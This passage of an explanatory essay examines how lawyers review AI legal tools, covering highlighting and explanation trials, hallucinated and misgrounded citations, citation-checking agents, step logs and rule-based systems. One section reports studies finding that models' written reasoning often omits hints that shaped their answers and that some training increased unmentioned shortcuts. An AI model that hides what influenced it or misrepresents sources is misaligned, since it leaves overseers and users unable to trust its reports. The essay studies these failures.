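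Both results can be right. Judges with more than a hundred cases a month and little support may write many drafts that a language model can easily improve, whereas the Minnesota students whose work got worse had started with careful memos and had 20 minutes to keep AI from weakening them. The good results share less in their timing than in the users' ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. The students at the first task had the sources, time to read and a defined question, and the trained judges knew which requests were risky. A reviewer who first sees the work once it is finished, on an unfamiliar subject and close to a deadline, has none of these advantages.

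That supports one human-centred claim, that help should come while the lawyer is still working out the answer. It gives less support to the view that people and machines should never share a task, because students working with AI did better than students alone in most of these comparisons. Supporters of separation could fairly reply that the students had been told exactly how to share the work. The four trials neither prove nor refute the case for a checkpoint, because none of them gave anyone a finished AI document with known errors and counted how many they found.

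### The missing experiment

A randomised trial would settle most of this. Experts would plant errors in one AI tool's work on one set of client files: invented cases, real cases that don't support the point, a wrong assumption about the facts, and the omission of a binding decision. Practising lawyers would then be randomly assigned to three groups. The first would get the finished document and an "approve" button. The second would get the same analysis, with the same errors, through a decision-centred display like the one in the lease example. The third would do the work by hand.

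The researchers would record the time taken and count the errors that survive in each group. They would also count the correct statements that lawyers wrongly changed, because a display that makes people suspicious of everything would do well if only surviving errors were counted. They would have to use the same underlying model throughout, so that better answers aren't mistaken for an effect of the interface. They should run the test late in the day, when the lawyers have other work waiting.

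If each lawyer saw one planted error, and the new interface raised the share of lawyers who caught it from 60% to 75%, such a trial would need about 150 lawyers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Planting several errors in each file would reduce the number of lawyers needed, though not in proportion, since a careless lawyer tends to miss more than one. Most law schools still could not afford the trial, but the companies that sell these tools easily could. Microsoft, which already counts how many of its legal assistant's edits users keep, could show half of its test users a different screen, but it would also have to pay someone to work out which edits the lawyers should have refused.

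## What the tool should show: highlights, summaries, explanations or arguments

No one has yet run the planted-error trial with practising lawyers, so the best evidence about what a tool should show comes from comparisons of simpler displays: highlighting in the original document, a summary of it, an explanation of the tool's answer, and evidence on both sides. The case for human-centred design depends on some of these helping people decide better than others do. If people decided equally well whatever the screen showed, developers would have little reason to build more than an "approve" button. Some displays do lead to better decisions, but they are not always the ones that make people most confident.

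### Two editors and two kinds of highlighting

Thomson Reuters employs legally trained editors who summarise the allegations in new court cases, which run from 10 to 100 pages. To draft these summaries, the company trained a model on 800,000 cases that its editors had already summarised. In a blind test, editors judged about 75% of the model's summaries publishable with minor edits, compared with 88% of those their colleagues had written. The company therefore kept the editors as reviewers, but they still had to go through the whole case to check a one-sentence draft.

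In *Towards Explainable AI* (2021), Norkute, Herger and their colleagues at Thomson Reuters tried to shorten that check with highlighting. One kind used the model's attention scores, which reflect how much the model draws on each word of the source as it writes each word of the summary. The researchers averaged these scores and shaded the high-scoring words in darker blue. The other kind, which did not use the model's workings, shaded the sentences in the case that shared the most wording with the summary, all in the same blue.

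Two editors took part, each with more than ten years' experience of the editorial system. Their median time per case was 83 seconds with attention highlights and 148 seconds without. Highlighting by text overlap made almost no difference (118 seconds against 119.5). The editors said that the paler attention highlights often marked details worth adding to the summary. In one case, the highlights helped an editor correct a summary that described an insurance dispute as a car accident. With the overlap highlights, the editors felt they had to check the highlighting as well as the summary.

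Two editors are a very small sample, and their speeds varied a lot for reasons other than the highlights. One editor's median time without highlights fell from 132 seconds in the first round to 72 seconds three weeks later, as fast as that editor had been with highlights. Nobody measured whether the faster reviews produced good summaries.

The attention scores covered only about the first 4,800 words of a case, and everything after that stayed white regardless of its content. The editors, however, had the impression that the software had processed the whole case. One saw no injuries in the shaded text and felt confident that the shading would have caught any. Allegations usually come early in the document, so the gap may rarely matter, but an editor who treats unshaded text as evidence is relying on a check that didn't cover the later text.

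### The trial with 206 law students

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested the attention highlights on a much larger group in *Building a Better Lawyer*. They gave each of 206 students from nine US law schools three complaints, the documents that start a civil lawsuit. The complaints concerned race discrimination at work, a broken company agreement and debt collection. The students answered questions with the text beside them. The researchers randomly gave them highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither.

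Students without AI took about 22 minutes on average, and those with highlighting alone took under 16, or 30% less. The summary alone saved no time, which isn't surprising, because one sentence about the dispute doesn't help a student find the state where a company has its address for service. Students with both displays were faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlighting alone. The evidence for that last difference is weak, because chance alone could produce one as large up to one time in ten, and the researchers had not specified the comparison in advance.

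Students might have saved time by being careless, so Nielsen and colleagues measured quality in several ways. They counted correct answers to questions about the facts and legal claims, and the four groups all scored between 85% and 88%. They also asked students whether the plaintiff deserved to win. The display has no bearing on the merits, so a difference between groups would suggest that it had distorted the students' judgement. As signs of effort, they measured the length and reading level of the students' written reasons and how much of the text was copied from the complaint. They also recorded whether each student had scrolled to the end. None of these measures differed detectably between the groups.

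These checks would have caught a large loss of quality but could have missed a small one. The test on correct answers could rule out a difference of about seven percentage points, so highlighting might still have lowered the share of correct answers by three or four points. The students' written reasons averaged about 160 characters, a sentence or two, and nobody graded them as legal argument.

A more serious limit is that the students saw only good AI output. Thomson Reuters supplied 100 randomly chosen complaints, and the researchers drew only from the 58 whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish. Because the trial didn't test highlighting on cases the model had misread, it provides no evidence about overreliance. The students also had no time limit, unlike most junior lawyers.

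Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which owns the model and uses it commercially. The Swiss university ETH Zurich paid for the trial, and a contract guaranteed the researchers' freedom to design, analyse and publish it. The contract is reassuring, but the trial used only good output, which favoured the product.

Nobody knows exactly why the highlighting worked. Students with highlights did no better on the questions whose answers the software had highlighted. In an earlier paper on the same students, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) used scrolling records to show that highlights did not change the share of time readers spent on each part of a complaint. This is some evidence against the worry that lawyers will read only the highlighted parts, but the analysis compared students who had a summary with students who had a summary and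 highlights. It left out the group with highlights alone, which had saved the most time. The same paper mentions an experiment by Branting and others in which highlights from a model that predicts legal outcomes did not demonstrably make people faster or more accurate.

Highlighting may therefore be better suited to finding something in a document than to deciding a case. A student looking for an address knows when they have found it, but a judge can't confirm from the highlighting alone whether a claim should succeed.

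### Why explanations can make errors harder to catch

A lawyer who can see the reasons for an answer ought to notice when those reasons are bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea with questions chosen so that people and the AI were about equally accurate. In earlier experiments the AI had usually been much more accurate than its users, so anything that made them defer to it raised their scores. Online workers judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

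On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right and the AI got 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence got 89%. When the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, they got 88%. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes unaided. Only 2% of the LSAT participants whose comments the researchers analysed said they had used the explanations to check the AI.

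The explanations in that experiment came from older software or from human experts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with text from modern chatbots. They gave 308 American adults hard two-choice factual questions along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

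| What the screen showed | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and source links | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Source links were the only addition that made people more likely to accept right answers and clearly less likely to accept wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong answers almost back to its original level. The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click, but this may be because careful people click more.

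Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Agreement with the wrong answers was 83% when the explanation had no contradiction and still 70% when it had one.

The best display in this trial depends on how often the tool is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If people behaved the same way with a tool that was right 95% of the time, they would decide correctly in 77% of cases with links and an explanation, and 71% with links alone. But a lawyer who rejects a right answer usually loses only the time it takes to do the research by hand, while one who accepts a wrong answer may lose the case. On these figures, links alone would be better if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 14 times as much harm as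 rejecting a right one, which could easily be true if the wrong answer made the lawyer miss a deadline for suing.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model appeared to make people rely on the AI more without making them more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made people slower and less likely to outperform the AI.

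In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found one task on which explanations clearly helped. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten LSAT questions with ChatGPT-5's answers, choosing the questions so that six of the answers were right. Students who saw only the answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw the model's explanations scored 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. They corrected 47.5% of its errors, compared with 27.5% for students without explanations. Explanations that human experts had written for Bansal's study raised the score only to 55.5%.

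In another of their experiments, with picture puzzles, explanations raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. The students first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI. They got 37% right alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

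Cohen and colleagues suggest that words explain verbal reasoning better than they explain shapes. A student can compare each step of an LSAT explanation with the passage in the question, much like checking a legal argument against a contract. That is encouraging for legal tools, but the puzzle and LSAT experiments also used different models and explanations, and each LSAT group had only 20 students. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. None of these experiments on explanations tested practising lawyers at their own work.

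### When checking is cheaper than starting again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains the mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Its example is a maze. If software reports that a maze has a way out, the user has to solve the maze to check. If the software also draws the route, the user can see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall.

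Most explanations are less useful than the drawn route. A reader who learns that "refreshing" influenced the AI's classification of a beer review knows something about the AI but still has to read the review to check the answer. Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did better without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and because they were arguing that verification matters, they had a reason to see it where the results were good.

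Their account fits the later evidence fairly well. A source link lets the user check an answer, while a fluent paragraph may only make it sound right. The account also explains why a display helps more with some kinds of answer than others. A route drawn through a maze proves that there is a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, a lawyer can open a link to clause 9 and confirm that the contract requires written notice, but can't confirm from any link that the parties never amended the clause.

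People may not check an AI's answer even when the tool makes it possible. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people will accept the AI's answer about as often as they would without an explanation. Explanations should reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier.

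In an invented example, a solicitor thinks her AI tool misreads one contract in 20, and that an error she missed would take her ten hours to put right. Checking a contract therefore saves her at most 30 minutes on average, a twentieth of ten hours. She won't reread the contract, which takes an hour, but she will follow a link to the clause, which takes two minutes. If the tool improves to one error in 500, the check saves her just over a minute on average, and she stops following the link too. Her client may have far more at stake than ten hours of work, so the firm has a reason to require the check even when it doesn't save her time.

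Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes users think about the problem themselves, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists cognitive forcing among the main remedies for overreliance.

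Thinking first may also make people too attached to their own answers. Cohen's students committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. They scored only 50% after seeing it, although the screen had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, went with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether committing early helped or hurt.

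In legal work, writing a full answer before seeing the tool's could take hours and use up the time the tool was meant to save. The tool could instead ask the user for one small part of the answer. In a debt case, for example, a clerk might have to find the date of the last payment in the file and enter it before the tool showed its own.

### Evidence about the user's own theory

Miller's evaluative AI drops the recommendation and gives evidence for and against the user's own hypotheses.

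Suppose two companies negotiated a software licence by email and fell out before signing anything. The customer's lawyer thinks the emails already amount to a binding contract and enters that as her hypothesis. The tool shows her the supporting evidence, which is an email agreeing the price and start date and a record that the customer paid the first invoice. It also shows that the supplier headed its emails "subject to contract", a phrase English lawyers use to avoid being bound before signature. She then enters the supplier's likely position, that the companies were still negotiating. The email about the price fits that reasonably well, but the payment is harder to explain. She now knows that the argument will probably be about whether the payment overrode the heading.

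A tool that recommends answers might have given "binding contract" and cited the price and the payment as support. All of that would have been accurate, and the lawyer would have had less reason to look for the heading.

The earlier trial of evidence for and against each option is encouraging, but it did not involve lawyers. Bansal and colleagues tested a rough version of the idea by having the AI explain its two most likely answers instead of one. People in the pilot study were less inclined to follow the AI's mistakes, but overall accuracy did not improve in either the pilot or the main study, and fewer people in the pilot found the double explanations useful. The AI still recommended an answer and chose the alternative, so this was not a full test of Miller's proposal.

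Evaluative AI also depends on the user having a good hypothesis. An experienced commercial lawyer will think of the "subject to contract" point, but a trainee may test only the hypothesis the client wants to be true. The tool could suggest others, though a trainee may take the first suggestion as a recommendation.

### Claim, attack and exception

Argumentation-based explanation sets out an answer as arguments that attack one another, much as lawyers do. An invented dispute over a late restaurant shows how it works:

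- **Claim:** the builder owes the restaurant damages, because he finished eight weeks late.
- **Attack:** he owes nothing, because the contract excuses delay caused by extreme weather, and a storm closed the site for eight weeks.
- **Exception:** the excuse does not apply, because the builder had to give written notice within 14 days and there is no notice on file.

The software first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which here is only the exception. It then rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, so it rejects the weather excuse. No remaining argument attacks the claim, so the software accepts it. If the restaurant's lawyer then finds an email about the storm that the builder sent on the ninth day, she can add it as an attack on the exception. The software would then reject the exception and accept the weather excuse, and the restaurant would lose.

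The lawyer therefore knows from the display to check whether the builder sent a notice, and she can see what follows from the answer without rereading everything else.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that argumentation-based explanation suits law better than the alternatives because legal rules are defeasible, meaning they hold unless an exception defeats them. They describe how to express a precedent as two such rules, one for each side, and a third that settles which wins. In the restaurant case, one rule makes late builders pay, another excuses builders who gave notice of extreme weather, and the third gives the excuse priority when both apply.

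They also describe simpler explanations that work by changing the facts. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the result, such as giving notice on the ninth day. A semi-factual explanation gives a change that would have made no difference. Without a notice, for example, the builder would have lost even if the storm had lasted twelve weeks. Both can save a lawyer from spending time on facts that don't matter.

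Highlighted words can't do this. Gultekin-Várkonyi argues that lists of influential features don't suit law either. She adds that there are no well-developed standards for judging whether a legal tool's explanation is good.

The weak point is getting the arguments into the software. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that turning cases into formal rules is complex, and that the approach still needs testing in courts. A language model could draft the arguments, but it might leave one out. The method correctly works out which of the listed arguments succeed, but it can't detect missing ones. If the weather clause were left out, the display would show a claim with nothing against it, which looks stronger than the same claim in an ordinary letter.

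### Are explanations a substitute for legal reasons?

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) object to much of this effort in *The Case Against Explainability*. They find four purposes behind the law's requirement that officials give reasons. Having to give reasons makes the official decide more carefully. Reasons help the person affected challenge the decision. Giving them also respects both the official and the person affected as capable of reasoning. Finally, reasons strengthen the official's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they know the grounds.

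They argue that the explanations AI gives to the people it affects fail at the first three purposes. A judge who has to write reasons slows down and worries about an appeal or the opinion of colleagues, but these pressures don't affect a program. Technical explanations are often rough approximations that a layperson can't use to mount a challenge. They also doubt that a machine can show respect for anyone's reasoning. But AI explanations serve the fourth purpose very well, because a language model can write convincing grounds for a wrong answer. People may then accept a bad decision that they would otherwise have fought.

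This argument is strong when software makes the decision. But Wasserman Rozen and colleagues assume throughout that a machine has replaced the human decision-maker, and most legal tools leave a lawyer or judge in place. The explanation then has a different purpose, to help the professional find mistakes before deciding. The professional must still give reasons to the client or the parties, and still feels the pressure that makes people careful. Norkute argues in *AI Explainability* that designers should find out what users will do with an explanation and build it for that task. The two kinds of highlighting at Thomson Reuters support her argument, since both showed editors where a summary might have come from but only one made them faster.

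The reply fails if the professional simply adopts the machine's reasons. A judge who pastes a tool's explanation into a judgment skips the work that was meant to make the decision careful, and gives the parties the persuasive text that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues warn about, with a judge's authority behind it. Some of the Pakistani judges did ask JudgeGPT to supply their reasoning. Adopting the machine's reasons is harder when the tool shows linked passages and competing arguments instead of a finished draft, because the judge still has to turn the material into reasons.

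## Whether the tool's reasoning can be traced

Linked passages help a judge write reasons only if the links are right. People may call a legal tool traceable because it provides source links, which lead from a statement to the document behind it; a step record, which lists the searches the software ran, the documents it opened and the edits it made; or the model's stated reasoning, which is its own written account of how it reached the answer. What a lawyer can verify differs among the three.

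*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of a client who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether she has 30 days to appeal. An AI tool answers yes and links to Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil appeals. But Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. If the client came in on day 40, a lawyer who relied on the tool's answer would wrongly tell her she was too late.

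Suppose the tool also supplies a step record and some stated reasoning. The record lists a search for "civil appeal deadline" and one retrieved passage, paragraph (A). According to the stated reasoning, the model considered the exceptions and found that none applied. The lawyer can open the link to confirm that the rule exists and read what it provides, and if she reads on she will find the 60-day paragraph. If the software wrote the record automatically, rather than the model composing it afterwards, she can learn from it which passages the tool retrieved, but not how the model interpreted them. She can judge whether the stated reasoning is a good legal argument, but its text cannot confirm that the model considered any exceptions, and the record suggests that it did not.

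### Real sources that do not support the claim

The standard vocabulary for faulty citations comes from *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of commercial legal research tools by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025). They call a response correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question. A correct response is grounded if its key statements validly cite relevant legal documents, and misgrounded if it cites a source that does not support the statement or does not apply. A hallucination is any response that is incorrect or misgrounded. An answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it counts as a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

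This is stricter than the way some of the companies use the term. LexisNexis had advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would pass that test even if it attached *Brown v. Board of Education* to every answer.

Their examples show that a tool can cite a real case for a false statement. Westlaw's tool reported that the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money, when the Court had held the opposite. It also reported that an appeal court had found a statute unconstitutional. The judgment contained those words, but they described the defendant's argument, which the court rejected. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case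 that another judge had decided.

Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways a legal answer can lack proper authority, one of which is citing a source that does not exist. A real source may be a dissent presented as binding law, come from the wrong state, concern a different stage of the case, or be out of date. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 model applied a doctrine that the Supreme Court had overruled the month after the model's training data ended.

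Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that evaluators keep a record for every claim that could change what the user does. Each record would list the authority, jurisdiction, date, stage of the case and legal force of the source, and label how well the source supports the claim. The label a hurried lawyer most needs is probably "partial". For example, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives only partial support to the claim that a particular appeal is due in 30 days, because it sets that deadline for ordinary civil appeals and the appeal may not be one. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on 18 answers they had written themselves, so their pilot shows that people can apply the scheme but does not measure any product's failure rate.

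### Error rates since 2024

Magesh and colleagues asked each tool about 200 questions between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI was accurate (both correct and grounded) on 65% of them and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Thomson Reuters' other tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. GPT-4, without retrieval, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each contained more statements that could be wrong and took longer to check.

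These figures are out of date because the companies have since changed the products. Thomson Reuters disputed its figure at the time. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *There is no free benchmark* that the company responded by citing a 10% error rate from its internal testing. The company's test questions may have been easier or more typical of what customers ask, but outsiders can't tell without seeing how it built the test.

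Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested newer tools in July 2025 on 200 US research questions, with lawyers and law librarians grading the answers blind. Three specialist legal products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their cited sources. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69% overall, against 74% to 78% for the AI products, though they lost some marks because their answers were brief. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, and any vendor could withdraw before publication, which probably biases the results upward.

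Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* is a harder test of 2026 models. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement on a list that averages about nine items. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed on 55.77% of questions, and four others came within a percentage point. This is lower than 80%, but a model that met each of nine requirements 94% of the time, independently, would score about the same. An AI model grades the answers, so some marks will be wrong.

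Better models have not steadily reduced invented citations either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates exclude real cases cited for the wrong point. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 too.

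The tests suggest that research tools in 2025 got roughly four in five answers right, and that the strongest 2026 models still leave something out or get something wrong in nearly half of their answers to hard questions. None of the later tests covers the current LexisNexis and Westlaw products. Court records show only that users of these products still file documents containing errors. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

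Vendors have become more careful about what they promise. LexisNexis went from claiming its product was "hallucination-free" to claiming it reduces hallucinations, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). Thomson Reuters (August 2026) acknowledged that an answer can cite a real authority that does not support the point attached to it. The problem is common in court. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counts 933 cases with this problem among the 2,203 AI cases that a public tracker then listed.

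### Software that checks the citations

If people are slow to check whether a case supports a claim, a second program could do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for such programs from 1,300 excerpts. Most came from real appeal briefs into which the researchers had inserted errors. They then gave several models access to legal databases and the web.

An agent running on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained one. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark were wrong, so in an ordinary brief with fewer errors, a larger share of the agent's flags would be false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of the passages it flagged contained one.

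Nearly all the models caught more than 80% of the non-existent cases. GPT-5 also caught 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, which take a person longest to check. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases. Missing data also produced false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a search of the free database CourtListener did not find, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about two thirds of them as fake. GPT-5, which searched other sources, flagged a quarter. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) similarly argues that reported hallucination rates depend on the coverage of the reference database.

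A checker must also be able to report that no available source fits. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions. For each passage, a model has to choose from five options the holding for which the court cited a case. Demir added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the altered passages. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

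Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the altered passages. But it also rejected every option in 26% of the passages where the right holding was present, compared with less than 8% for the text-generating models. Requiring a text-generating model and a decision model to agree halved the wrong citations but sent more passages to a person. That tradeoff is often worthwhile, since an unnecessary referral is usually less harmful than a wrong citation.

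Other tools leave the verdict to the reviewer. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats errors in AI summaries as inevitable and focuses on pointing out omissions and unsupported claims. Buyers should still ask how hard a checker's test was. Guha and colleagues describe a company that advertised more than 94% accuracy at recognising when one case had explicitly overruled another, a task that very simple word-counting programs do almost perfectly.

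### A log that somebody can read

Source links show where the statements in an answer came from, but not which searches failed. A lawyer worried about omissions therefore also needs the record of the tool's steps.

A usable record of a research task starts with the question as the tool received it and the date of the search. It lists each database and the exact search terms, because a lawyer who sees that the tool searched only for "year-end bonus" will know to try "annual performance bonus" too. It identifies the documents the tool opened, the passages it retrieved from them, and the results it never opened. It keeps the text before and after each edit. It also lists failures, such as a database that did not respond or a citation the tool could not find.

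An agent can record all of this in a log so long that nobody will read it. In Liu's tests, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and the excerpts in the benchmark averaged about three and a half citations. At that rate, checking a brief with 40 citations would take about 175 steps. In 39.7% of its runs, the agent looked up the same citation more than once, usually after reaching a dead end. In 29.5% of runs, it hit the 30-step limit, sometimes before it had checked everything. A lawyer reading the full log would have to notice, among the repeated searches, that the agent never settled one of the citations.

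The log is poorly suited to a lawyer who wants to know about each citation, because it lists events in the order they happened. Liu and colleagues faced a similar problem with the agent itself, as an earlier design lost track of its decisions when the sequence grew long. They solved it with a running list of every citation, quotation and stated holding, each marked correct, hallucinated or pending. A lawyer could read such a list in a few minutes and go straight to the pending items.

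But the model writes that list, so "correct" is only the model's own assessment, and each entry should link to the automatic log of the search that supports it. The summary is still needed where EU rules require high-risk systems to keep records, because a log that satisfies an inspector may be useless to a lawyer who has ten minutes to read it.

### Whether models report what influenced them

A step record covers what happened outside the model, such as searches and edits. Many tools offer only the model's stated reasoning as an account of what happened inside it. Researchers can test whether that account is faithful by introducing a known influence on the model's answer and checking whether the stated reasoning mentions it.

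*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint was presented as information from unauthorised access to a system, the figures were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so a lawyer should not assume that a detailed explanation includes everything that influenced the answer.

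METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a more reassuring result later in 2025. When a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning almost always showed the model using it. A model can therefore use a simple hint without mentioning it, but it is harder for it to do a long calculation without writing some of it down. Training can also make written reasoning less complete. Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

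Lawyers often word questions to a tool in ways that suggest the answer they want. A solicitor might write that her client "is hoping the claim is still in time" and receive three good paragraphs explaining why it is. She can't tell from those paragraphs whether her wording affected the answer. She can find out more by asking again in neutral words, and then once more as if she acted for the other side. If the answer changes depending on which side she says she acts for, she knows not to rely on it.

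### Using an argument without trusting its author

An unfaithful argument can still be a good one. In the debt case with the overlooked August 2019 payment, suppose a tool advises that the creditor sued in time. The lawyer can check the payment against the account statement, the four-year limit against the statute and the filing date against the court's stamp. If these are right and no other rule applies, the claim is in time, whatever caused the model to write the argument. Lawyers already check their opponents' briefs this way, knowing that the writers have good reason to leave out what troubles them.

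Tracing the tool's reasoning only works for steps that someone can check separately. "No later decision has changed the rule" is a single step in the argument, but checking it means repeating the search. "The delay was reasonable" is a judgement that the lawyer has to make herself. An argument can also be misleading because of what it omits, even if every step is sound. If a solicitor's hopeful wording led the model to drop the best point against her client, checking the remaining points would not reveal the omission.

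### Systems whose trace is the derivation

Older, rule-based legal software avoids the faithfulness problem. People write the law as if-then rules, and the program applies them to facts the user supplies. For the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, one rule would be that if the case is civil and a federal agency is a party, the deadline is 60 days. The program prompts the user for the parties, applies the rule and prints it beside the answer. The printed trace is faithful because it consists of the steps the program used to reach the answer.

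The trace can accurately show reasoning that is wrong. If the programmer left out the 60-day rule, the program would answer "30 days" and show exactly how it got there. But a lawyer could find the gap by reading the rules once, and the correction would apply to every later case. With a language model, checking one memo gives little assurance about the next.

Writing rules by hand is slow, and hybrid systems give part of that job to a language model. In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) sketch a method that combines a language model, legal decision paths and a Bayesian network. The decision paths lead from a series of questions to a legal outcome, and the Bayesian network calculates how probable a conclusion is given the known facts. They illustrate the method by using a section of the California Vehicle Code to determine whether a self-driving car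 may start its engine. If a language model turns the statute into questions, the reasoning can be traced only from those questions onward. A person still has to compare the questions with the statute, though only once for each version of the law.

Neither kind of system handles vague terms well. Constant and colleagues note that many laws are deliberately vague to leave room for interpretation. A rule can check whether 60 days have passed, but no list of rules can settle in advance whether a builder finished within a "reasonable time" after a flood, a strike and two changes to the plans. Rules also work poorly when precedents conflict or a case raises facts nobody foresaw. Adding probabilities helps with uncertain facts, but a 70% probability that the time was reasonable still depends on somebody's view of what "reasonable" means.

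The program can prompt the user to decide that point and can record the answer. This is probably the best design available for deadlines, fees and eligibility tests, where the law is mostly fixed conditions. For an argument about negligence, the program would leave nearly all the work to the user.

### Whether law needs the cause or a justification

Judges can't trace their own reasoning very well either. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) cites psychological research showing that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards. A judge may have made up her mind during the opening speeches and found the supporting authorities that evening. An appeal court tests only whether her published reasons support the result, and if they do, the judgment stands. The paper recommends holding AI, for now, to a standard of explanation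 similar to the one people face. On this view, a lawyer needs a valid justification from the tool, and demanding the true cause of its output would hold it to a standard that courts don't meet.

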